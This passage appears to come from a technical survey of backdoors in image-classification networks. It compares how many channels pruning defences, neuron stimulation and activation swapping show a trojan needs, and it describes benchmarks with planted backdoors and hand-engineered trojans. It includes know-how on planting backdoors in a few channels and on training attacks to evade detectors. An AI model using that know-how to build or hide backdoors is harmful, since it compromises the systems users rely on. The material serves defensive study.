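| RNP | Patch | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 41 channels | 100% → 0.20% | 1.18 |
| RNP | Trojan (trigger optimised to excite chosen neurons) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 48 channels | 99.90% → 2.23% | 0.59 |
| RNP | Blended | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 28 channels | 100% → 0.33% | 0.48 |
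| RNP | Clean-label | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 103 channels | 100% → 8.87% | 1.72 |
| RNP | SIG (wave pattern) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 73 channels | 90.86% → 0.43% | None |
| RNP | Input-dependent | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 59 channels | 99.97% → 15.24% | 1.18 |
| RNP | WaNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 92 channels | 99.10% → 10.98% | 0.84 |
| RNP | Feature collision | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 155 channels | 100% → 1.80% | 3.74 |
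| RNP | DFST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 83 channels | 100% → 4.61% | 1.74 |
| RNP | AWP (small changes to trained weights) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 40 channels | 94.39% → 1.04% | 0.06 |
| RNP | LIRA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 112 channels | 100% → 13.51% | 0.45 |
| RNP | Adaptive blend (built to evade defences) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 78 channels | 71.86% → 1.09% | 1.78 |
| Magnitude | Patch | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 30 channels | 100% → 0.47% | 0.32 |
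| Magnitude | Clean-label | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 30 channels | 98.93% → 0.62% | 0.37 |
| Magnitude | WaNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 30 channels | 98.81% → 3.64% | 0.37 |
| Magnitude | Feature collision | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 30 channels | 100% → 1.87% | 2.38 |
| Magnitude | DFST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 30 channels | 100% → 20.40% | 0.71 |
| ANP (Wu and Wang) | Blended | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 233 neurons | 100% → 0.46% | 1.38 |
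| Shapley | Patch | VGG-11-based, CIFAR-10 | All | About 1% of neurons | 99.57% → 0.06% | 0.42 |
| Shapley | Patch | ResNet-18, traffic signs | All | About 1% of neurons | 100% → 0.48% | 2.92 |
| Weight change | Patch | PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 70% of the weights in 15% of channels | 95.03% → 0% | 10.38 |

In the rows where the attack success rate is still 10% or more after removal, the removed channels aren't a disabling set in the usual sense, so these results don't bound the number of channels that must be removed to stop those attacks.

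### Why the true number may be lower

When pruning stops the attack, the number of channels removed is an upper limit on the number that must be removed, partly because these methods prune channels in a fixed ranked order. In the example above, if the ranking puts channel B ahead of channel A, pruning deletes both channels when deleting A would have been enough.

The methods also aren't designed to find the smallest set. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, trained a program by trial and error to choose which channels to delete, rewarding it for weakening the backdoor and for keeping clean images correctly classified. In the last convolutional layer of one backdoored ResNet-18, the program deleted 136 of the 512 channels, while RNP and Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) each deleted 33. It deleted so many partly because it was also rewarded when removing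 some channels slightly improved performance on clean images. Li, Yu and Yi acknowledge that many of the 136 deletions were unnecessary. Pruning by clean activation deleted 88 channels in that layer, none of which looked important to the backdoor.

Rules that protect accuracy can also stop pruning too early. In a test reported in *TARE* (2026), ANP deleted as many channels as it could without losing more than two points of clean accuracy, but the average ASR was still 51%, and ANP cleared the backdoor in only 3 of 14 cases. Lin and colleagues found that RNP also fell short on PreAct-ResNet-18, leaving an ASR of 24.97% for the patch and 79.74% for the blended trigger. In these cases the method didn't find a small set of channels whose removal disables the backdoor, but one may still exist.

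The same applies to an experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, who pruned channels in order of their reconstructed trigger-activated change. After pruning, the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 69.89% and the blended attack on traffic signs 56.08%, and they conclude that pruning alone cannot fully remove these backdoors. But Li, Jiang and Yi reduced the ASR of a Trojan attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.92% by deleting 30 channels. The high ASRs are more likely due to the ranking than to pruning itself, since the reconstructed change doesn't show which channels the real trigger uses.

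The experiments don't establish a useful lower limit on how many channels must be removed, because nobody can test every combination. After RNP deleted its first 23 channels, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time, but deleting a different 23 might have stopped it.

Restoring deleted channels one at a time could tighten the counts with little extra compute. After finding 30 channels whose deletion stops the attack, one could restore each in turn and keep it restored if the attack stays off. Every channel still deleted at the end would be necessary, given the others, though the set might still not be the smallest possible.

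### Breaking the chain

A disabling set can also be much smaller than the set of channels that respond to the trigger, because the signal has to pass through one layer after another. Suppose six early channels detect a patch and feed two channels in the middle of the network, which excite twenty late ones. All 28 respond, and the late ones may respond most strongly, but deleting the two in the middle stops the attack.

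Li, Yu and Yi found signs of such chains. They used the size of the weights linking two channels in adjacent layers to measure how strongly the channels were connected. Backdoor channels tended to connect strongly to backdoor channels in the previous layer, while clean channels barely connected to them. The paper illustrates this pattern without measuring how consistent it is, but one would expect it if training builds a separate path for the trigger.

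Li and colleagues tested where the path can be cut by restricting RNP to one stage of the network at a time:

| Stage searched | Channels deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 9.98% | 73.37% |
| 2 | 67 | 9.40% | 88.60% |
| 3 | 62 | 9.01% | 93.10% |
| 4 | 55 | 6.50% | 93.61% |
| All | 41 | 0.20% | 92.22% |

Deleting channels in any one stage stopped most of the attack, so the signal must pass through all four. The masks seem to have covered only the last convolution of each stage. If so, RNP deleted 56 of 64 channels in stage 1 and 67 of 128 in stage 2. Losing that much of a layer could disrupt almost anything, so the results for these early stages need some caution. In stage 4, RNP would have deleted only 55 of 512 channels, and clean accuracy rose slightly, so that deletion is much more specific to the backdoor.

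Searching the whole network gave a smaller set and a lower ASR. One reason may be that the effects of partial cuts multiply across stages. If the deletions in each of four stages let 30% of the trigger's signal through, less than 1% reaches the end ($0.3^4 = 0.0081$).

Shortcuts make the attack harder to stop because they carry a signal around a deleted channel. Li, Yu and Yi saw that the trigger activated channels with almost the same numbers in the last two pairs of convolutions in a ResNet-18, so they treat channels with the same number throughout a stage as one unit and delete them together. In stage 4, the shortcut convolution and the second convolution of each pair all add to the same final feature map, so silencing that map takes three deletions.

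## Can switching on a few channels reproduce the attack?

Pruning experiments test which channels an attack needs. To test whether a few channels are sufficient, researchers can raise their activations on clean images and check whether the network outputs the target label. Wu and Wang saw predictions drift to the target class without the trigger, but their search perturbed every channel at once, so it doesn't show how few are enough.

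### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) stimulated neurons individually. The name stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the practice of stimulating brain tissue with electric currents. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a clean image through the network and record every activation.
2. Force one neuron through a range of levels while holding the rest of its layer at the recorded values.
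3. Record every class's score at each level.
4. Repeat this with images of different classes, and rank the neurons by how strongly and consistently they raise the score of a single class.
5. For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, try to build a trigger that excites it, and check whether that trigger changes the labels of other clean images.

As the level rises, each class score follows a line made of straight segments, because the later layers consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so Liu and colleagues sample the line instead of calculating it exactly. They take extra samples wherever neighbouring points don't lie on a straight line.

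The ranking in step 4 depends on how much neuron $j$ can lift class $c$ on the image where it has the least effect:

$$\mathrm{lift}_c(j) = \min_{x}\Big[\max_{v} Z_c(x;\,a_j=v) - Z_c(x)\Big]$$

Here $Z_c(x)$ is the normal score of class $c$ on clean image $x$, and $Z_c(x;\,a_j=v)$ is its score with neuron $j$'s activation forced to $v$. Images that already belong to class $c$ don't count. A neuron ranks high if its largest lift is far above its second largest.

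Suppose one neuron raises the airplane score by 8 and no other class's score by more than 2, a gap of at least 6. A second neuron raises the airplane score by 12 on some images but by only 1 on others, so its lift is 1. A third raises the airplane score by 9 and the ship score by 8, a gap of 1. The first neuron ranks highest. The other two more likely detect ordinary features, such as one that airplanes and ships share.

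Step 5 searches for a small trigger that excites the chosen neuron and leaves the rest of its layer unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that this should work only for backdoor neurons. Ordinary neurons respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so a change that strongly excites one usually affects others.

The tests covered 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without, using one clean image per class. The triggers included patches, faint patterns and photo filters. For every combination of architecture, dataset and trigger trained for the study, the reconstructed triggers sent at least 90% of the test images to the target class. Among backdoored networks from other researchers, the lowest figure was 77%. In clean CIFAR-10 networks, the most effective "trigger" worked on 80% of images, although only 2 of the 20 clean VGG networks reached that figure.

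### Is one neuron enough?

The method assumes that stimulating a single neuron can raise the target class's score without help from other neurons. Liu and colleagues say this held in every backdoored network they studied but might not hold for more sophisticated attacks.

Most of the networks had several such neurons. The researchers called a neuron compromised if the trigger built from it performed within five percentage points of the best trigger for that network. They found an average of 3.1 to 5.3 compromised neurons per network for CIFAR-10 (depending on the architecture), 2 for ImageNet and 8 for a pair of face-recognition networks. They built triggers for only ten candidates per network, so the count couldn't go above ten.

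These are counts of neurons, not channels. As in *BadNets*, a neuron here is a single position in a feature map, so five compromised neurons could all be in one channel or each in a different one.

The results also don't prove that one neuron is enough by itself. The success rates are for pictures with a reconstructed trigger, which may also excite other neurons because the search only discourages this. However, in 15 networks with patch backdoors, Liu and colleagues found that triggers built from all the compromised neurons together were no better than triggers built from one, which gives some support to the assumption that one is enough.

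They then trained networks in three ways meant to spread the backdoor over several neurons. One kept activations within a layer as even as possible. The other two kept activations on triggered images close to those on clean images, either on average or for the neuron with the largest difference. The attacks still had a 100% success rate. ABS detected all of these networks, but only after the researchers built triggers for the top 40 candidates instead of the top 10.

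Spreading the backdoor made individually effective neurons harder to find but did not eliminate them. The researchers stopped increasing the pressure to spread the backdoor once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 3%, so an attacker willing to lose more accuracy might do better.

*FaceHack* (2020), which uses facial characteristics such as a smile as triggers, reports that several neurons in the second-to-last layer peak when the trigger is present. Several neurons can respond strongly even when each could reproduce the attack alone, so the paper's conclusion that ABS could not detect these backdoors doesn't follow. The networks in which ABS succeeded also tended to have several compromised neurons.

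### Amplifying channels that respond to the trigger

In an earlier experiment, Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor in their US traffic-sign network would survive if a user adapted the network to Swedish signs. The experiment focused on three groups of neurons that responded only to the sticker.

In this scenario, the user keeps the convolutional layers and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The adapted network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs but only 61.6% accurate on signs with a sticker. A network adapted from a clean original was 72.7% accurate on clean signs and 70.2% accurate on signs with a sticker, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the backdoor.

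Gu and colleagues then went back to the US network, multiplied the weights leading into the three groups by a fixed factor, and repeated the adaptation:

| Factor | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy with sticker | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Amplifying these few groups more than doubled the gap, so they clearly carry information about the sticker that affects later layers. But the sticker was still in the image, so this doesn't test whether the groups can produce the attack without it.

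The attack also had no target class. The new fully connected layers were trained without stickers, so nothing in their training would have linked these neurons to a particular label. If the neurons were inactive during retraining, their outgoing weights probably stayed close to their random starting values, and a sticker would then change the scores more or less at random. A few channels may therefore be enough to detect a trigger, while the choice of label depends on the layers after them.

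The loss of clean accuracy is surprising if the groups really output zero on clean signs, since multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero. Accuracy may have dropped because the amplification applied to the input weights but not the biases. Suppose a neuron has a weighted sum of 0.5 on a clean image and a bias of −1. The total is −0.5, so it outputs zero. Multiplying the weights by 10 raises the total to 5 − 1 = 4, and the neuron switches on without a sticker.

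### Why sufficient and disabling sets differ in size

Suppose a trigger switches on $n$ channels, each adds the same amount to the target class's score, and any $k$ of them are enough to produce the target label. The attack works as long as at least $k$ channels are left. To stop it, a defender must leave no more than $k-1$, so the number to remove is

$$n-(k-1) = n-k+1$$

With $n = 10$ and $k = 3$, three channels can reproduce the attack, but the defender has to remove eight to stop it, because removing seven leaves three. With $n = 4$ and $k = 3$, reproducing the attack still takes three channels, but removing two stops it.

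If any one of the $n$ channels that carry a backdoor can produce the attack alone, the defender has to remove all $n$, but if the attack needs all of them, removing any one stops it. *Neural Cleanse* reports that 1% of a layer's neurons could produce the attack but stopping it meant removing about 30%, which looks more like the first case.

Real channels don't contribute equally. Suppose four channels add 5, 3, 3 and 1 points and the target class needs at least 6. Two channels are enough to produce the attack, so the formula gives three as the number to remove. But removing just the 5-point channel and one 3-point channel stops the attack, because only 4 points remain.

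The formula still gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest disabling set. If no set of fewer than $k$ channels can produce the attack, leaving only $k-1$ channels at their triggered values always stops it. This holds even if the channels interact, provided that $n$ includes every channel that responds to the trigger and "removing" a channel means returning it to its clean value.

Interactions arise because later layers don't just add up their inputs. Suppose the trigger raises channels A and B from 0 to 1, and a channel in the next layer computes

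$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1.5)$$

This channel outputs 0.5 when both A and B are on, and zero otherwise. If the attack depends on that output, neither A nor B is sufficient alone, and removing either one stops the attack. If the constant is −0.5 instead of −1.5, either channel is sufficient alone, and the defender has to remove both to stop the attack. A and B have the same activations in both cases, so the defender can't distinguish the cases by measuring how strongly A and B respond to the trigger.

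A trigger can also raise channels that lower the target class's score. Switching these on along with the others weakens the attack, so adding channels to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Pruning such a channel makes the attack stronger.

### What stimulation and pruning can get wrong

Stimulation can push a channel beyond any value it reaches in use. In the example with a constant of −1.5, forcing A to 2 switches on the next channel without B:

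$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2 + 0 - 1.5) = 0.5$$

A then looks sufficient by itself, although the trigger never raises it above 1.

Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a handwritten-digit network with a backdoor. An ordinary neuron and a backdoor neuron had similar stimulation curves, and both seemed able to raise a class's score. But no image, clean or triggered, raised the ordinary neuron's activation above 1.8, which was too low to have that effect. Triggered images raised the backdoor neuron's activation to 10.4.

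A defender who stimulates neurons only up to the highest value seen on clean images would miss a dormant backdoor channel, because the channel never reaches its working level on those images. ABS instead checks whether a change to the picture can drive the neuron high enough.

Clean networks also have channels that can force a label. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, ABS built a "trigger" that looked like antlers and turned most images into deer. Most deer in the training images have antlers, so the network had learned to rely on them. The problem is worse for attacks that need to change only one class of image. Liu and colleagues found a deer "trigger" in a clean network that worked on every test image of one class.

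Such false alarms can be common. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran ABS on networks from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US research agency IARPA. With settings that allowed fairly large triggers, ABS flagged 254 of 276 networks with polygon-shaped triggers, but also 218 of 552 clean ones. Many of the competition's networks had to distinguish very similar artificial road signs, so a small change to the symbol could turn one class into another. Finding a neuron that can force a label is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor by itself.

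Pruning has a different problem, because it sets a channel to zero, which may be an unusual value for that channel. Suppose one channel outputs about 5 on every image, with or without the trigger. A second channel, in the next layer, multiplies this output by 2, adds a bias of −10, and adds the signal from a trigger detector. Normally the first two terms cancel, so the second channel passes on the trigger signal. Setting the first channel to zero lowers the sum by 10 on every image, which can block the signal and stop the attack, even though the first channel never responded to the trigger.

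Setting the channel to its average clean value of 5 would avoid this. A dormant channel's average is already close to zero, so pruning it has little effect on clean images. The more active a pruned channel normally is, the less certain it is that the attack stopped because the channel carried the backdoor. High clean accuracy after pruning makes general damage less likely, but it doesn't rule out a case like this one, where the affected channel mainly serves the backdoor.

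### Swapping activations between clean and triggered images

A cleaner test uses only activations that the network actually produces. It runs the same picture with and without the trigger, then exchanges the values of chosen channels between the two runs. Write $g(x)$ for a layer's output on the clean picture $x$, $g(x')$ for its output on the triggered version, and $h$ for the rest of the network. The mask $M$ is 1 for the chosen channels and 0 for the others. The channels are sufficient if

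$$h\big(g(x')\odot M + g(x)\odot(1-M)\big) = \text{target class}$$

and they are a disabling set if the reverse swap restores the original label:

$$h\big(g(x)\odot M + g(x')\odot(1-M)\big) = \text{original class}$$

The swap keeps each channel within its normal range and doesn't set any channel to zero. The test is still imperfect, because the combination of values may be one that no real picture produces. In a ResNet, the swap has to come after the shortcut's values are added, or the shortcut will carry the original signal around it.

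Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, ran a version of the first test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor. They split the last convolutional layer's activations into the part most sensitive to the trigger and the rest. When they combined the sensitive part from triggered images with the rest from 100 randomly chosen clean images, the network still output the target label 95.32% of the time.

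This is good evidence that part of the layer's activity is enough to reproduce the attack, whatever the rest of the picture contains. It doesn't show how many channels that part occupies, because Wang and colleagues define it as a direction, a fixed mixture of activations that could include many channels. To reconstruct triggers, they approximate the direction with a mask limited by default to 10% of the layer, which would be about 819 of the 8,192 values in a standard CIFAR ResNet-18. They don't say how large the part was in the swapping test.

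Finding this part without the trigger may be harder. Xu and colleagues, who developed the BAN detector, report that a rival method for separating clean and backdoor features can fail on patch backdoors. They think this is because the patch changes the last layer's features too little to stand out.

*EX-RAY* swaps activations in both directions. Given two sets of images, it looks for the smallest mask that gives each set the other's label. When the sets are clean pictures and the same pictures with a trigger, these two requirements are the tests for a sufficient set and a disabling set. The mask can take values between 0 and 1, which mix the two activations, so its size needn't be a whole number of channels.

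Requiring the swap to work in both directions matters because a swap might change the label either by adding features of the target class or by suppressing features of the original class. In one clean network, Liu and colleagues compared the mask that turns one class into another with the mask for a reconstructed trigger that causes the same mistake. The masks had only one entry in common when the swap had to work in one direction, but they overlapped heavily when it had to work in both.

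*EX-RAY* uses this overlap to sort real backdoors from false alarms. It treats a trigger as a natural feature, like the antlers, if the trigger works through the channels that normally distinguish the two classes, and as a backdoor otherwise. On the polygon-trigger networks, this reduced false alarms from 218 to 19, but also reduced the number of backdoored networks detected from 254 to 198.

Most of the backdoors that ABS found therefore seemed to work largely through channels that don't normally separate the two classes. The 56 that *EX-RAY* dismissed may have used more of the channels that do. In one of these, the trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed mainly in whether the sign had a red or white border. But ABS had reconstructed the triggers, so some of the overlap in channels could come from differences between the reconstructed and real triggers.

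Swapping could also test the 30 channels that Li, Jiang and Yi deleted to stop a patch attack. Copying their triggered activations into a clean run would show whether these channels are also enough to produce the attack. Restoring their clean values in a triggered run would show whether the attack stops without setting anything to zero.

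## Do the methods find the right channels, and do they agree?

The attack success rate (ASR) can fall after pruning even if the pruned channels didn't carry the backdoor. The pruning may have damaged the whole network, or cut off a signal that the real backdoor channels needed.

One way to check a pruning method is to see if it picks the channels that respond most to the real trigger. Iwahana and colleagues treat trigger-activated change (TAC) as the ideal measure of this response, and say that earlier methods often choose channels that match it poorly. But a channel can have a high TAC and little effect on the label, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the method or TAC is wrong. A better test needs networks in which researchers already know where the backdoor is.

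### Planting backdoors in chosen channels

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, built 1,654 such networks. They started from clean VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs (the VGG networks have no shortcuts). Their procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the channels in every layer by how much they contribute to the clean network's predictions.
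2. Choose channels with neighbouring ranks in every layer. A set takes one or two channels per layer, or 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer.
3. Fine-tune only these channels and the final scoring layer on poisoned images, and leave all other weights unchanged.
4. Set the chosen channels to zero, and keep the network for the collection only if its ASR falls by more than 50 points.

The patch, blended and Trojan attacks work this way. The fourth attack, SRA, differs at step 3, where the attacker trains a small separate network to recognise the trigger, puts it in place of the chosen channels and cuts its links to the rest of the network.

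Xiao and colleagues tried 55 sets of channels for each combination of attack, architecture and dataset (2,640 in all) and discarded 37% of the results in step 4. The attack may have failed from the start in some of the discarded networks. In others, it may have worked without the chosen channels, because the retrained scoring layer could also learn to use the trigger's effect on unchanged channels.

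The retained networks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99.28%. Zeroing the chosen channels lowered the ASR by 88.79 points on average and clean accuracy by 10.07 points.

A backdoor needs very few retrained channels. Retraining one or two chosen channels per layer of VGG-13, or 10 to 20 of its 2,944 channels, gave an average ASR of 99.57% and clean accuracy of 91.54% on CIFAR-10. However, the chosen channels may not work alone. When Xiao and colleagues zeroed all the other channels in the traffic-sign networks, the ASR of the three poisoning attacks fell by 71 points on average. This also destroyed the networks' ability to recognise signs, so it is a harsh test of whether the chosen channels are enough.

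### Scoring the methods against the known answer

Xiao and colleagues then ran six methods on these networks and scored each by how well its picks matched the chosen channels:

$$\text{score} = \frac{W\,|S|}{|S \cup P|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of channels that hold the planted backdoor, $P$ is the set the method picked, and $|S \cup P|$ is the number of channels in either set. $W$ is the share of the planted channels' total contribution on triggered images that comes from the ones the method found. Suppose ten planted channels contribute equally, and a method picks ten channels, five of which are planted. Then $W$ is 0.5, $|S \cup P|$ is 15, and the score is 5/15, or 33%.

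The paper gives no score for random guessing, but it is easy to estimate. If the planted channels make up a share $p$ of each layer, a random pick of the same size scores about $p/(2-p)$. These are the CIFAR-10 scores, averaged over the four architectures:

| Method | What it looks for | 1–2 channels per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | High channel Lipschitz bound | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% |
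| ANP | Harm when disturbed | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| SLICER | Low contribution on clean images | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| deepmufl | Effect of altering the channel | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | Change under a reconstructed trigger | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Fine-pruning | Low activation on clean images | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Random pick | – | Under 2% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

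Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) did much better than chance, and CLP found most of the smallest backdoors. Deepmufl, a general tool for finding faults in neural networks, did only slightly better than chance on the larger sets. The comparison is unfair to Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, which searched only the last layer before the class scores and so couldn't find planted channels in earlier layers.

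CLP's score falls steeply as the backdoor gets larger. A likely reason is that when many channels carry the backdoor, none of them has to be especially sensitive. CLP's outlier threshold can't be the reason, because Xiao and colleagues gave every method the number of channels to pick in each layer it searched. CLP also did badly with some other triggers. In VGG-13 networks with SIG, the wave-pattern attack, it scored 77% on the smallest sets but only 2.5% and 4.4% on the 10% and 20% sets, which is worse than chance.

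The methods are given the number of channels to pick, so the scores also don't measure whether they can determine that number themselves. A method could rank the channels perfectly and still select three times too many because its threshold is too low. The counts of 41 or 233 channels from earlier pruning experiments depend on such thresholds, and this test doesn't check them.

### Stopping the attack without finding the channels

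Xiao and colleagues also pruned the channels that each method picked, and compared the results with pruning exactly the planted channels. Each cell gives the fall in ASR and then the fall in clean accuracy, in points, averaged over the four architectures on CIFAR-10:

| Channels pruned | 1–2 per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planted channels | 95 / 0 | 84 / 13 | 91 / 24 | 95 / 46 |
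| ANP's picks | 80 / 9 | 93 / 5 | 89 / 15 | 78 / 35 |
| CLP's picks | 95 / 0 | 79 / 17 | 59 / 46 | 27 / 54 |

With 5% of each layer planted, pruning the channels ANP picked reduced ASR more, and clean accuracy less, than pruning the planted channels themselves. Yet ANP's score was only 39%, which would mean that it found just over half of the planted channels if they all contributed equally. The planted channels also help classify clean images, so pruning all of them lowers clean accuracy, while ANP tends to pick channels that the network can do without. A method can therefore give good results after pruning even if it gets nearly half of the channels wrong.

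A method can also lower the ASR a lot with picks that are no better than random. In the ResNet-34 networks with 20% of each layer planted, deepmufl scored 11.2%, almost exactly what chance would give. Pruning its picks still lowered the ASR by 58.5 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 56.5 points, from about 70% to about 13%, so the pruned networks could hardly recognise anything.

Neural Cleanse shows a third way for this to happen. In the VGG-13 networks with one or two planted channels per layer, pruning the channels it picked in a single layer lowered the ASR by 84.8 points. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same channels on clean images instead, the ASR fell by only 1.6 points. They explain that pruning cuts the path from the backdoor to the class scores but leaves the backdoor channels in earlier layers.

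Fine-tuning exactly the planted channels lowered the ASR by 90 to 95 points and slightly raised clean accuracy for every set size. Correctly locating a backdoor, especially a large one, is therefore useful because the defender can repair the channels instead of deleting them.

### Planted backdoors may not be typical

The main weakness of this test is that Xiao and colleagues forced the backdoor into a fixed share of every layer of a finished network. Ordinary poisoning trains all the weights together from the start without restricting where the backdoor forms, so the backdoor might use thirty channels in one layer and almost none in another. Step 4 also favours backdoors that depend heavily on the chosen channels, which makes them easy to locate.

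The larger sets are especially artificial. With 20% of each layer planted, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged between 59% and 72%, depending on the architecture, compared with about 90% for the clean networks, a drop that a user would notice.

The "correct answer" is also inexact, because it lists every channel that was allowed to change, and the backdoor may not need all of them. If a backdoor planted in 100 channels uses only 20, a method that finds just those 20 gets a lower score for missing the other 80.

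In one check of whether the planted backdoors are realistic, Xiao and colleagues compared their planted versions with a VGG-13 network that had learned the patch attack in the ordinary way. They found similar relative changes in TAC and in the Lipschitz bound. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covers only one architecture and one attack. The scores probably rank the methods reasonably well but are a poor guide to how many channels a method would get right in an ordinary backdoored network.

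### Trigger response and influence rank attacks differently

Even when the right channels are unknown, we can check whether different measures agree. Tajalli and colleagues ranked their 76 backdoored ResNet-18 networks by TAC, by the channel Lipschitz bound and by the TAC-UCLC product (TUP), which combines the two. They then measured the agreement between each pair of rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

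The average agreement was 0.50 within a dataset and 0.27 with all four datasets combined. The combined figure is lower partly because activations have different scales on different datasets. It is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.52. Some of the agreement exists only because TUP is calculated from the other two measures, which hardly agree with each other.

Tajalli and colleagues treat the bound as a measure of a channel's influence on the output, and describe two ways in which it can part from TAC:

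- A channel can be influential but have nothing to do with the trigger. A channel that detects wheels might strongly affect whether the network chooses "truck", and not react to a small patch in the corner. Pruning it lowers clean accuracy and leaves the attack working.
- A channel can respond strongly to the trigger but have little effect on later layers, so pruning it only inflates the count.

Chance in training adds to the disagreement. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of the attacks with new random seeds, TUP always ranked them in the same order, and TAC mostly did (average agreement 0.67). The bound's rankings were unrelated from one seed to the next (−0.07), so they are unlikely to agree consistently with another method's.

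These figures compare attacks rather than channels, so they don't rule out the correlation across channels that Zheng and colleagues saw in one network. The rankings also use the highest bound in the whole network but the highest TAC in only the last convolutional layer, so the two values often come from different channels.

### What evaluations usually leave out

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined how 183 papers on backdoor defences tested their methods. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Most papers used one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet. A method that works on these networks may depend on something specific to them, such as a ResNet's shortcut connections.

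Most papers also chose their thresholds and other settings by experiment, with no rule for setting them when the attack is unknown. This matters less for counting the channels an attack needs, where a researcher can use the real trigger and try every threshold, than for defence. A researcher testing whether a method finds the backdoor channels shouldn't choose the threshold that gives the lowest ASR, because a defender wouldn't know the ASR.

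Results from a single run can also be unreliable. Abad and colleagues ran a range of defences ten times each on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half. They didn't test fine-pruning, ANP, CLP or Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), so these may be steadier.

Most of the papers don't discuss what the defence does to a network without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 and found that average clean accuracy afterwards ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%, depending on the defence.

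### Controls for a localisation claim

A claim that a method has found the channels that carry a backdoor needs several controls:

- Prune random sets of the same size, with the same number of channels in each layer. If a method stops an attack by deleting 30 channels, and none of 100 random sets of 30 does so, the choice of channels mattered. Matching by layer is important because the early layers have far fewer channels to lose.
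- Run the same procedure, with the same settings, on clean networks. Every channel it picks there is a false alarm. If ANP pruned 200 channels from a clean network, a count of 233 in a backdoored one would say little about the size of the backdoor.
- Fix the threshold beforehand, using other networks and other attacks.
- Test the method on planted backdoors without telling it how many channels to pick.
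- Repeat the search on the same network with different clean images and random starting points, and check whether it picks the same channels. Then retrain the network with new seeds and compare the counts and the layers, since the channel numbers won't match.
- Give the picked channels their clean-image values while the trigger is present, instead of setting them to zero, and check that the attack still stops.
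- Repeat the test on an architecture without shortcuts. Xiao and colleagues' scores were about 2.2 times as high on VGG networks as on ResNets, so success on one family is weak evidence about the other.

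## How few units can a deliberately engineered trojan use?

Pruning a trained backdoor gives an upper limit on the number of channels it needs, but doesn't show how few a backdoor could use. Engineered trojans help show this because the attacker edits the weights, bits or structure of a trained network directly, and so knows exactly which units changed. If the edited network still classifies clean images well and gives the target label when the trigger appears, changing that many units is enough for a backdoor.

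However, an attack can also use units that the attacker didn't change. The number of these additional units is small for some of these trojans and very large for others.

### Chosen neurons and replaced subnetworks

In the Trojaning Attack, published by Liu, Ma and colleagues in 2018, the attacker picks a few neurons in a trained network, designs a trigger that strongly activates them, and retrains the network to link them to the target class. The attacker may pick very few neurons, but retraining can also change many other weights, so we can't infer from their number how many units the finished backdoor uses. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) deleted 48 channels to stop a Trojan attack and 41 to stop an ordinary patch attack, so there is no sign that aiming the trigger at a few neurons produces a smaller backdoor.

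Subnet Replacement (SRA), which Qi and colleagues published in 2022 and which is among Xiao and colleagues' planted backdoors, gives a clearer count. The attack replaces as few as one or two channels per layer with a separately trained detector. The replacement channels aren't connected to the others until the final layer, so they contain the whole detector.

### Setting weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, chose the new weights by hand instead of training them. They point out that a single neuron can compute a logical "and", "or" or "not", so an attacker with enough neurons could in principle build any rule for when the backdoor activates.

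A trained network has plenty of room for such additions. When Hong and colleagues silenced the filters of a convolutional network one at a time, accuracy fell by less than 5% for about 90% of them. An attacker who needs only a few filters therefore has many to choose from, though the result doesn't show that all 90% could be silenced together.

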